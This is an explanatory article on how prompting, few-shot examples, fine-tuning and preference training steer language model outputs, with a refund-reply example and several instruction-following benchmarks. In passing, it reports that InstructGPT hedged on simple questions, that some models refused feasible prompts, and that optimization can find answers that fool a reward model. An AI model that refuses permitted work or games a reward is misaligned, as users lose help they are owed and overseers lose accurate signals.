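# The limits of prompting, few-shot examples and instruction tuning in steering language model outputs

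## How prompts, examples and training change what a model writes

A language model is a program that continues text. Given an opening, called the prompt, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and software then picks one at random in proportion to those likelihoods. Steering a model means changing which continuations are likely, so that it answers the question, follows a company's rules, or favours one acceptable answer over another. People mostly do this by writing instructions in the prompt, adding a few examples of good answers to it, or training the model further on instructions paired with good answers. They can also train it on people's comparisons between answers, which is more expensive. All of these methods work to some degree, but they differ in how finely they can express a preference and how well their effects carry over to untested prompts.

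### One draw from many possible answers

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the prompt and on whatever it has written so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chat models, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, that gives

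$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. The user sees a single draw from this distribution. A second try with the same prompt can give a different answer, so one good reply is weak evidence that an instruction worked. What steering changes is how often each sort of reply turns up.

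Take a shop that allows refunds for 30 days. On day 45 a customer writes to ask for the money back on a jacket. The shop has a language model answer its mail, and these are four candidate answers, that is, four of the replies the model might write:

- A: "I'm sorry the jacket didn't work out. Refunds end after 30 days, so I can't return your money." This is correct, kind and short.
- B opens with the same sentence and reaches the same decision, then goes on for four more paragraphs about the policy and the reasons for it. It is correct and kind but long.
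- C: "No. Refunds end after 30 days." This is correct but curt.
- D: "I'm sorry the jacket didn't work out. I've returned your money today." This is kind but wrong.

A model gives each possible reply some probability, though usually a tiny one. If a reply has 60 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.7, that exact wording comes up about once in two billion draws. It therefore makes more sense to ask how often the model writes something similar. A particular long reply is usually less probable than a particular short one, because its probability is the product of more numbers below one. The model may still write long replies most of the time, because there are so many more of them.

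### Changing the prompt

The formula leaves the person steering with two things to change, the prompt $x$ and the weights $\theta$. (There is also best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one that scores best. It leaves the distribution alone and filters what comes out of it.)

Prompt engineering means choosing the wording and layout of $x$. The shop could add the 30-day rule and a request for a kind, brief reply above the customer's message. Or it could paste in three old complaints with the replies its staff liked. Each pair of an input and a wanted output is called a demonstration, and putting a few of them in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. Neither method changes the model's weights, and the effect lasts only while the added text is in the prompt.

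Chat products format text with a chat template, which Lambert describes as code that labels each message with a role, usually system, user or assistant. It joins the messages into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each begins and ends. A business puts its standing instructions in the system message, which customers normally do not see. Lambert's example is an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate. The template ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. The refund rule, the demonstrations and the customer's complaint therefore all reach the model as parts of one $x$. If the model follows the shop's rule despite the customer's pleading, that is largely because of how developers trained it to treat the roles.

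### Changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given target answers. Someone collects prompts, writes or obtains a good answer for each, and adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss smaller. For one prompt and one target answer the loss is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

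Suppose the target answer is "No refund available" and each word is one token. Before training, the model gives "No" a probability of 0.5, then "refund" 0.8, then "available" 0.9. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the loss are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 1.02. The whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.36. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.38 and the probability of the whole answer rises to about 0.68.

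Developers use this same loss in the original training on web text. The main difference, apart from the data, is that the sum usually runs over only the answer's tokens, so the model does not also learn to predict what customers write. The formula also does not depend on who wrote the target. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives it as a low-compute way for a student model to imitate a teacher model, using only the tokens the teacher produced.

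The loss in the example depends only on the probability of the answer used for training. The other answers' combined probability fell from 0.64 to 0.32, and the loss would have been 0.38 however that 0.32 was divided among them. So if the shop trains on A, the loss directly rewards A but does not distinguish between B, C and D. Training on A still affects D because the two replies open with the same sentence. It raises the probability of that opening, which is a factor in the probability of D. Whether D becomes rarer overall depends on how far the probability of its continuation falls at the point where the two replies diverge.

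### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two or more answers to the same prompt and marking which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people like, and hard enough optimization will find answers that score well but read badly. RLHF is one form of preference optimization, the general name for training on comparisons or rankings of answers.

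*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two objectives. SFT trains the model to imitate answers that somebody supplied, while reinforcement learning updates the model from its own scored output. The paper also rewrites the SFT update as a reinforcement learning update in which every answer the model might generate gets zero reward, except an exact copy of the target. In the shop's case, B, C and D would all get zero, even though B is merely wordy and D gives away money. A reward model could give B a middling score and D a low one, if the people comparing the answers cared about the difference.

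### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Until 2020, the standard way to adapt a language model to a task was to fine-tune it, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on tasks without any further change to its weights. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only an instruction. The one-shot prompt added one demonstration, and the few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, which matched or beat models that others had fine-tuned to answer such questions from memory. Results were weaker on some other tasks, including some tests of reading comprehension and of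 whether one sentence follows from another.

Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot condition "unfairly hard" in some cases because an instruction can leave the format unclear. For example, a request for a table of 200-metre world records doesn't specify the columns. Demonstrations can show the format without anyone having to describe it. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognizes one it met in training. Trivia accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, and the difference matters for a preference that is specific to one organization.

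GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text, and base models do not reliably follow instructions. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. In 2021 and 2022, researchers addressed this problem with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, presented it as a combination of fine-tuning and prompting, in which developers train the model once on many tasks and users then steer it with instructions.

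OpenAI's InstructGPT added human comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these demonstrations produced a first model. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and the team trained a reward model on these comparisons. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts produced the final model.

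Contractors then judged the results on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They rated plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt higher, the SFT model higher still, and the models trained on comparisons highest. In direct comparisons, they preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. SFT used only roughly 0.1% as much computation as the original training of GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning stage used under 2%.

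The 71% does not show what prompting can do at its best, because little effort went into finding the few-shot prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and the team used the prompt with the highest reward-model score. Training, by comparison, used tens of thousands of prompts with human labels. Most of the test prompts also came from people writing for earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, although Ouyang and colleagues found much the same pattern on prompts written for GPT-3. The ranking of training above prompting looks solid for models of that generation, but the size of the gap is less certain.

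The same experiment gave an early sign that SFT loss and human preference can diverge. The loss on held-out examples began to get worse after one pass through the demonstrations, but the team trained for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. Human preference data also has problems. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The team suspected this was because its guidelines told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors also agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the preferences they expressed were partly an average over disagreements.

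### What today's chat models have already learned

ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and OpenAI said it had trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT. Developers have since added more stages and much more data. Lambert describes the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, as about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Recipes from 2026 keep this combination. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe in eight stages, begins with SFT on a mixture that includes 1.6 million general chat examples, and describes this stage as setting "the floor RL builds on". The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), which presents a Chinese model with downloadable weights, leads its account of later training with reinforcement learning. Commercial developers publish less. Anthropic's system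 card for Claude Opus 5 mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" and crowd workers who help through "preference selection", but gives no recipe.

Almost everyone who writes a prompt today writes it for a model that has had both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and this affects how to read experiments on prompting. Lambert gave the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was", to two models with 405 billion weights each. The base version of Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with scraps of web text about executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3, which developers built by training that base model further and which shares most of its knowledge, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

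If the shop adds "be kind and brief" and the model moves from replies like B to replies like A, the instruction has had an effect, but many thousands of earlier examples had already taught the model to follow such instructions. A base model might have continued the customer's letter instead. If a chat model keeps writing replies like B despite the instruction, the cause may be a habit it learned from training that rewarded the replies people had preferred in comparisons. A base model might not have that habit.

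## Stating a preference among several answers

Before the shop can judge whether an instruction, a few examples or training worked, it has to say what it wanted. It could name the best reply, choose between two replies, rank all four, or rank them and say how much better each is than the next. The amount of detail it gives limits what a test can later detect.

### From one best answer to a full ranking

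Four replies can be ranked in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If the shop says only that A is best, it rules out 18 of them. The other six differ in how they rank B, C and D, so the shop still hasn't said whether it is worse to ramble or to give away money by mistake. A demonstration in a prompt usually provides about this much information, because it shows one good reply and leaves the others out.

Four replies can be ranked in 24 orders. A pairwise comparison, such as "B is better than D", rules out half of them. The four replies form six pairs, and ranking all four settles all six. Judging the six pairs separately may not produce a ranking, though. Six either-or judgements can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those fit an order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

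Suppose the shop's order is A, B, C, D. It would rather ramble than be curt, and rather be curt than refund money it doesn't owe. This ranking settles any choice between two known replies, but the shop has to choose a prompt or a model, which produces a mix of replies. Say one prompt always yields B, while another yields A 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. If the shop values A at 10 points, B at 8 and D at 0, the riskier prompt is better, with an average of 9. If it values D at −50 instead, that average falls to 4 and the safer prompt is better, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

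### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce formulas

The usual way to attach numbers to a preference is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive weight $w$ and treats every comparison as partly random. Writing $i \succ j$ for "the rater picks $i$ over $j$", the formula is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

If A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, A beats B with probability 8/12, or 2/3, C with probability 4/5, and D with probability 8/9. These weights are only for easy arithmetic. A shop that almost never tolerates wrongful refunds could give D a weight of 0.01, and C would then beat D 99.5% of the time.

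Reward models output a score $r$ instead of a weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula with $w = e^{r}$, so the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. With the weights above, the scores are about 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Adding 100 to all four would not change any preference. The scores therefore show that A is better than D but not whether A is any good, and the shop learns nothing by comparing the scores of replies to two different letters.

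The formula also assumes more than a consistent order. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at exactly 4 to 1. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath's *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the first two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, so the third has to be about 0.778. Raters could agree on the order and still break this rule.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings. It works like drawing names from a hat without putting them back, with each answer's chance proportional to its weight among those still in the hat. For $K$ answers, numbered by their place in the ranking, the probability of that ranking is

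$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_{i+1} + \dots + w_K}$$

In the shop's case, A comes first with probability 8/15. B comes next with probability 4/7, because the remaining weights are 4, 2 and 1, and C then beats D with probability 2/3. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is the product of these, 64/315, or about 0.20. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

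That makes A, B, C, D the most likely of the 24 orders, but a rater following these weights would produce it only one time in five, and would produce A, B, D, C one time in ten. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, list near-ties and inconsistent annotators among the reasons a recorded ranking may be unreliable. One rater's ranking of four replies is better treated as a sample than as the correct order.

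### Measuring how strong a preference is

Most preference data records which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that strength from other information in the data, such as how quickly the rater decided. It ranks comparisons by this signal and trains a reward model to put larger gaps between the answers' scores where the preference seemed stronger. Because some raters are slower than others, it compares response times only within one rater's work.

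They tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. Using agreement among the four to measure the strength of a preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using the raters' own statements of strength ("slight" or "clear") added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time worked poorly as a measure, perhaps because it included the time raters spent explaining their choices.

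The result is useful, but agreement measures how many raters share a preference rather than how strongly each one holds it. Four raters might all prefer A to B only slightly. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained with these scores would write better replies.

### Trade-offs, context and disagreement

A single score per answer can represent any ranking without ties or cycles, but it works poorly when the ranking depends on something the score leaves out.

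Suppose someone wants replies that are both kind and brief, and three drafts get these marks out of ten for kindness and brevity: 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10. No draft beats another on both qualities, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. A manager who wants no reply to be terrible in either respect would choose the middle draft. A weighted sum of the marks would never select it, because with any weights that add up to 1, the middle draft scores 4 and one of the extreme drafts scores at least 5. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *COS-DPO* that varying the weights can recover the whole front when the front is convex, which this one isn't.

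That manager could still use a single score, for instance the lower of the two marks. So the fault here lies with the weighted sum. What any single score does lose is the reason for the ranking. If the shop later decides that brevity matters more, it can't work out the new order from the old scores. (A preference can also be for a certain amount of a quality, such as about 60 words, and then the distance from that target is what counts.)

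Missing context causes a similar problem. A customer in a live chat may want A, while one preparing a formal complaint may want the reasons in B. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can rank the two replies differently for these customers if the prompt shows which kind is writing. Otherwise, it has to give each reply the same score for both customers.

The same happens when users disagree. Suppose 60% of customers always prefer A to B and 40% always prefer B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry weights are 3 and 2, which predict that A wins 60% of the time. The weights would be the same if every customer were nearly indifferent and picked A 60% of the time. If the shop sends everyone A, it does little harm when customers are nearly indifferent, but when they disagree, the same 40% get a reply they like less every time.

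Knowing only the average preference barely helps a model predict what any one customer prefers. Guessing at random gives a training loss of 0.69 per comparison, using natural logarithms, and always predicting 60% lowers it only to 0.67. A model that knew which group the customer belonged to could get close to zero. The data may not even preserve the split. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets either used one rater per comparison or published only the combined verdict, which reduces a 60 to 40 split to "A is better".

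In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved that if the data comes from groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has some error that extra capacity cannot remove. They instead trained several scoring functions at once, and used 50 labelled examples per criterion to tune a small network that weights the functions based on the prompt and a written description of what the user cares about. On RPR, a dataset whose criteria include clarity, humour and scientific rigour, average accuracy rose from 0.659 with a single score to 0.822. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, it rose only from 0.763 to 0.783, and the single score did better on verbosity.

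The large gain on RPR probably overstates the benefit. The team had removed comparisons on which all criteria agreed from the training data, so the single score was trained on many contradictory examples. When they trained on a much larger general dataset instead and tested on RPR, the single score reached 0.80 and the mixture 0.81. Most of the "users" were also defined by a stated criterion rather than a real person's history of choices. The experiments show that a model can use a description of the user's priorities, but they provide less evidence about customers who never explain what they want.

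### When majorities go round in a circle

Disagreement can also leave a group with no ranking at all, even if everyone in it is consistent. Imagine three raters at the shop, all of whom put D last:

- One wants kindness first and brevity second, and ranks the others A, B, C.
- One finds a short apology insincere and would rather explain fully or just say no. That gives B, C, A.
- One wants the shortest reply possible, which gives C, A, B.

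Two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scoring system can match all three majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The best a Bradley-Terry model can do is give A, B and C equal weights and predict a 50% chance for each pair, even though two thirds of the raters agree on each pair.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, leaving ties aside, one score per answer can match the majority's choices if and only if there is no such cycle. In their simulations with three answers, about 6% of random mixes of the six possible rankings produced a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100%.

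This is weaker evidence against scoring than it may seem. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a Plackett-Luce-type model, with limits on how far apart the weights can be. Real raters often agree that some answers are bad, as all three did about D. A cycle also may not affect which answer is best. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them by a narrow majority, so the group has a best answer even though it has no full ranking.

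*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with a list of numbers for each answer, so that preferences can form a cycle. One can picture each list as an arrow. In the simplest version, the comparison between two answers depends on the angle from one arrow to the other. If the arrows for A, B and C point 120 degrees apart, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. This method was almost perfectly accurate on cyclic preferences that the team constructed to test it, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing.

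Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with arrows of any fixed size, the method can't represent certain cycles together with an answer that beats every member. They therefore added an ordinary score to the arrows, which improved results on RewardBench 2 by 1.23% with a small Gemma model. This modest gain suggests that a single score already captures most of what the benchmark tests, and that a team should worry about cycles only after dealing with simpler disagreements.

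Language models also make cyclic choices, which matters because developers often use the models as judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on repeated choices between items in four sets, including jokes and moral dilemmas. The cycles were too regular to be random noise around one ranking, even when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

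Chawla and colleagues read this as a sign that models hold plural preferences. That explanation fits the jokes better than another of their tasks, in which models had to say which of two US cities has more people. It took almost five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers there, and since the cities have a correct order, confusion seems a likelier explanation than a difference in values. Either way, a shop that uses a model to grade its replies can't assume the grades fit a single ranking.

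### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Two measures are common for checking a model against a stated preference. The first, ranking accuracy, is how often the model gives the preferred of two answers the higher probability. It can be calculated from pairs that people have already judged, without generating any text. With four ranked answers, Chen and colleagues used a stricter version that counts only a completely correct order, which a random ranking would achieve one time in 24.

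Longer replies tend to be less probable, so a model can fail a comparison just because people preferred the longer answer. Dividing each reply's log-probability by its length corrects for that, but the result no longer measures how likely the model is to write either reply.

Win rate is how often judges prefer one model's answers to another's. Both models answer the same prompts, and a person or another model picks the better answer each time. For a model $M$ and an opponent $M'$,

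$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M,\; y' \sim M'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken over prompts $x$ and over the answers $y$ and $y'$ that the two models write. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses this formula to check an automated judge against human votes on two versions of Google's Gemma model, over 900 prompts. The number depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge, so a win rate of 70% means little without all three.

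The two measures can give different results. Suppose three models write only replies A to D, and the opponent writes each a quarter of the time. The judge follows the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and two identical replies count as half a win.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Ranking accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 100% | 69% |
| Scrambled | 90% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 50% | 68% |
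| Flat | 28% | 26% | 24% | 22% | 100% | 51% |

The scrambled model ranks B, C and D in reverse order and so gets three of the six pairs wrong. Its win rate is still within about a point of the ordered model's, because both write A most of the time. (A model that always wrote A would reach 71%.) But the scrambled model would wrongly refund six customers in a hundred, compared with one for the ordered model. The flat model ranks all four answers correctly but is nearly useless, because it gives away money in more than a fifth of its replies.

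Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the right basis for evaluation. They start from two requirements: a model that always gives a better answer should score higher, and every answer should count in proportion to how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version that rescales the judge's probabilities, meets both. Ranking accuracy fails the second requirement, as the flat model illustrates. But the proof takes the judge's preferences as given, so if the judge is too lenient about wrongful refunds, a model that grants them will get too high a win rate. In that case, the shop would do better to count those refunds separately.

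Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to examine what training on comparisons changes inside a model, and they don't recommend it as a measure of quality either. When they trained a model with 2.8 billion weights this way, ranking accuracy and win rate both improved at first. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, so the model was getting better at telling the recorded answers apart but worse at writing its own.

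## Writing the preference as instructions, and how many a model can satisfy at once

The cheapest way for the shop to get more replies like A is to describe them in the system message. Pasting in the ranking wouldn't help much, because the next letter may be about a broken zip and none of the four replies would fit. The shop has to work out what made A better than the others and write that down as rules, for example:

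- Refuse refunds after 30 days.
- Be kind.
- Use at most 40 words.

Reply A follows all three rules. B breaks only the word limit, C only the rule about kindness, and D only the refund rule. B, C and D are equally bad if we count broken rules, but the shop would much rather send B than D. The list doesn't capture this preference because it doesn't rank the rules by importance.

One more sentence can restore the ranking A, B, C, D: "If a reply can't meet all three rules, drop the word limit first, then kindness, and never the refund rule." The instructions still don't account for how far a reply breaks a rule, so replies of 45 and 450 words count as equal violations of the word limit.

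If a prompt doesn't say which rule takes priority, the model follows its own tendencies. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models 444 prompts with conflicting rules, such as a ban on the letter e together with a demand for the word "telephone". All 15 models tended to break the same kinds of rule. In conflicts like the "telephone" one, they included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a rule about the sum of the numbers in the text, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never the other rule. The prompts hadn't set these priorities, so a shop that has its own should write them down.

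### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Models also break rules that don't conflict. The impossible prompts were a side test in Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, published in August 2026. The benchmark has 36 kinds of rule, which the paper calls constraints, and a program checks each one. The rules range from avoiding a single word to writing an exact number of paragraphs or a sentence that correctly states its own length.

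Each prompt asks for a short text on some topic and adds between 1 and 12 rules. Software picks the rules at random and throws out combinations that contradict each other. One prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no letter e, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

With a single rule, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. As the number of rules $k$ grew, their average success on each rule fell slowly, roughly following

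$$\text{success per rule} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each extra rule cut the rate to about 92% of what it had been. Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for up to eight rules, and it predicted those for 9 to 12 rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight rules, models still followed each rule about 41% of the time. They followed all eight only 5.7% of the time.

GPT-5.5 did best, following 98.4% of rules when given one at a time and 80.2% when given eight at once. The rate at which it followed every rule in a list first fell below half at seven rules. Claude 4.7 Opus reached that point at six rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer.

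Most of this collapse comes from multiplying the success rates for each rule. Suppose a model follows each of eight rules 95% of the time, and breaking one rule doesn't make it more likely to break another. It then follows all eight with probability $0.95^8$, or 0.66, and at 90% per rule the probability falls to 0.43. Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules, where 0 means no link and 1 means that two rules always fail together. The main exceptions had obvious causes, such as a wrong number of sentences, which breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count.

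By the same arithmetic, a rate of 41% per rule should give $0.41^8$, or 0.08%, far below the observed 5.7%. But 41% is an average over models whose rates at eight rules ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 alone contributes more than 1 percentage point of that, since $0.80^8$ is 0.17 and the average is over 15 models. Differences between rules explain some of the remaining gap, because some prompts happen to get mostly easy ones. For example, models obeyed a ban on a single word about 87% of the time, even in lists of eight or more rules.

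Some models also seem to break most of the rules in a list together. Over the whole test, Llama 3.1 405B followed 46.4% of rules but only 12.4% of complete lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 42.1% of rules and 39.4% of complete lists, which suggests that it often followed either every rule in a list or almost none. This pattern doesn't show up in the low average correlation because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair of rules.

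Part of the measured decline comes from output limits and refusals, and has little to do with losing track of rules. Some models used up their output limit on reasoning before they finished an answer. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed.

Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules. Most of the models tested broke down sooner. The shop may be able to use more rules than that, because the test includes some that few businesses would need, such as writing palindromic sentences. But the shop's word limit is one of the more fragile kinds of rule. Success on rules about structure and order, including exact counts, fell twice as fast as success on rules about particular words. The test has no rules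 about kindness or factual accuracy, because a simple program can't check them.

### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva tried three ways to raise the limit, each on three models. The first, asking the model to plan before writing, made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same token budget but no planning step. The larger budget did help by itself. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five rules instead of three.

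For self-correction, the model was given its own answer and asked to check and revise it. Success on complete lists rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) reports similarly modest gains from improving answers after the model had written them. The share of instructions followed rose by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

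Best-of-5 sampling drew five answers and counted the prompt as solved if any followed every rule. At best this added 22 to 24 points, where five independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. The five answers nearly always differed in wording, but the model tended to make the same mistake in each. Retries and self-correction each got the model to follow only one or two more rules. They also require a way to recognize a good answer, which is easy when the rule is a word limit but hard when the rule is to be kind.

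The remaining options are to get the model to follow each rule more reliably or to take some rules out of the prompt. Software can force a model's output into a required format by blocking any token that would break the format. The shop could also count the words in each reply and send only the ones that are too long back to the model.

### Rules that get in each other's way

Vasileva's main test excluded contradictory rules, but real prompts often contain some. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 rules at random without checking whether they conflicted. The three models they tested followed a single rule about 96% of the time. With 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

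In one eight-rule prompt, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to write JSON, a strict data format, which made it break four other rules, including those requiring a heading and all-lowercase text. The JSON rule was incompatible with nine others in the full set of rules.

Some pairs of instructions failed even though a model could have satisfied both. For example, no response both used exactly five bullet points and included a section on assumptions when instructed to do so. Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12% of feasible pairs failed this way, but their 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% excludes that estimate, so the true share may well be lower.

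Conflicts like these seem to contradict Vasileva's finding that rules fail almost independently. The most likely explanation is that Vasileva screened out candidate rules that fixed too many features of the text at once, as the JSON rule does. Elder and colleagues also found that growing tension between instructions explained an important part of the decline as lists got longer. For the shop, it makes sense to look for contradictions before worrying about the length of the list.

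Anand and Chattaraj then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list by grouping similar rules, merging overlapping ones, and adding a note on which rule takes priority when two conflict. On lists of 8 to 20 rules, the rewrite raised the share of rules followed, by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini. It made no reliable difference for Sonnet itself, perhaps because a stronger model already works out the structure while reading.

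Even with the rewrite, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of the rules in the longest lists. The comparison also tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the notes on priority contributed. Just reordering the rules by category barely helped GPT-5-mini, and at 20 rules it lowered Sonnet's rate from 63% to 50%.

### Why one test finds a limit of six and another of thousands

Other tests have used far longer lists. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 required words. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and described the results in a blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It had to extend the list to thousands of words because current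 models no longer missed any at 500.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five of the rules were about structure or exact wording, and the rest named words to use or avoid. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) combined up to ten rules in ManyIFEval that they had checked for compatibility.

| Test | Rules | What counts as success | Result |
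|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | Up to 12, including exact counts | Every rule followed | GPT-5.5 falls below 50% at 7 |
| Harada and colleagues | Up to 10, all compatible | Every rule followed | 57% at 5, 21% at 10 |
| Eliav | Up to 160, mostly about words | Every rule followed | Claude Sonnet 5: 94% at 10, 24% at 40, 0% at 80 |
| Anand and Chattaraj | Up to 20, some contradictory | Share of rules followed | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 60% at 20 |
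| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Up to 500 required words | Share of rules followed | Best model: 68% at 500 |
| Arize | Thousands of required words | Share of rules followed | GPT-5.5: about 99% at 5,000 |

GPT-5.5 has trouble with 7 rules in one test but is nearly perfect with 5,000 in another, largely because the tests define success differently. A report with 99% of 5,000 required words is missing about 50 of them, so it fails by Vasileva's standard. A model that followed each rule independently 96.5% of the time would score only about 24% at 40 rules, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.

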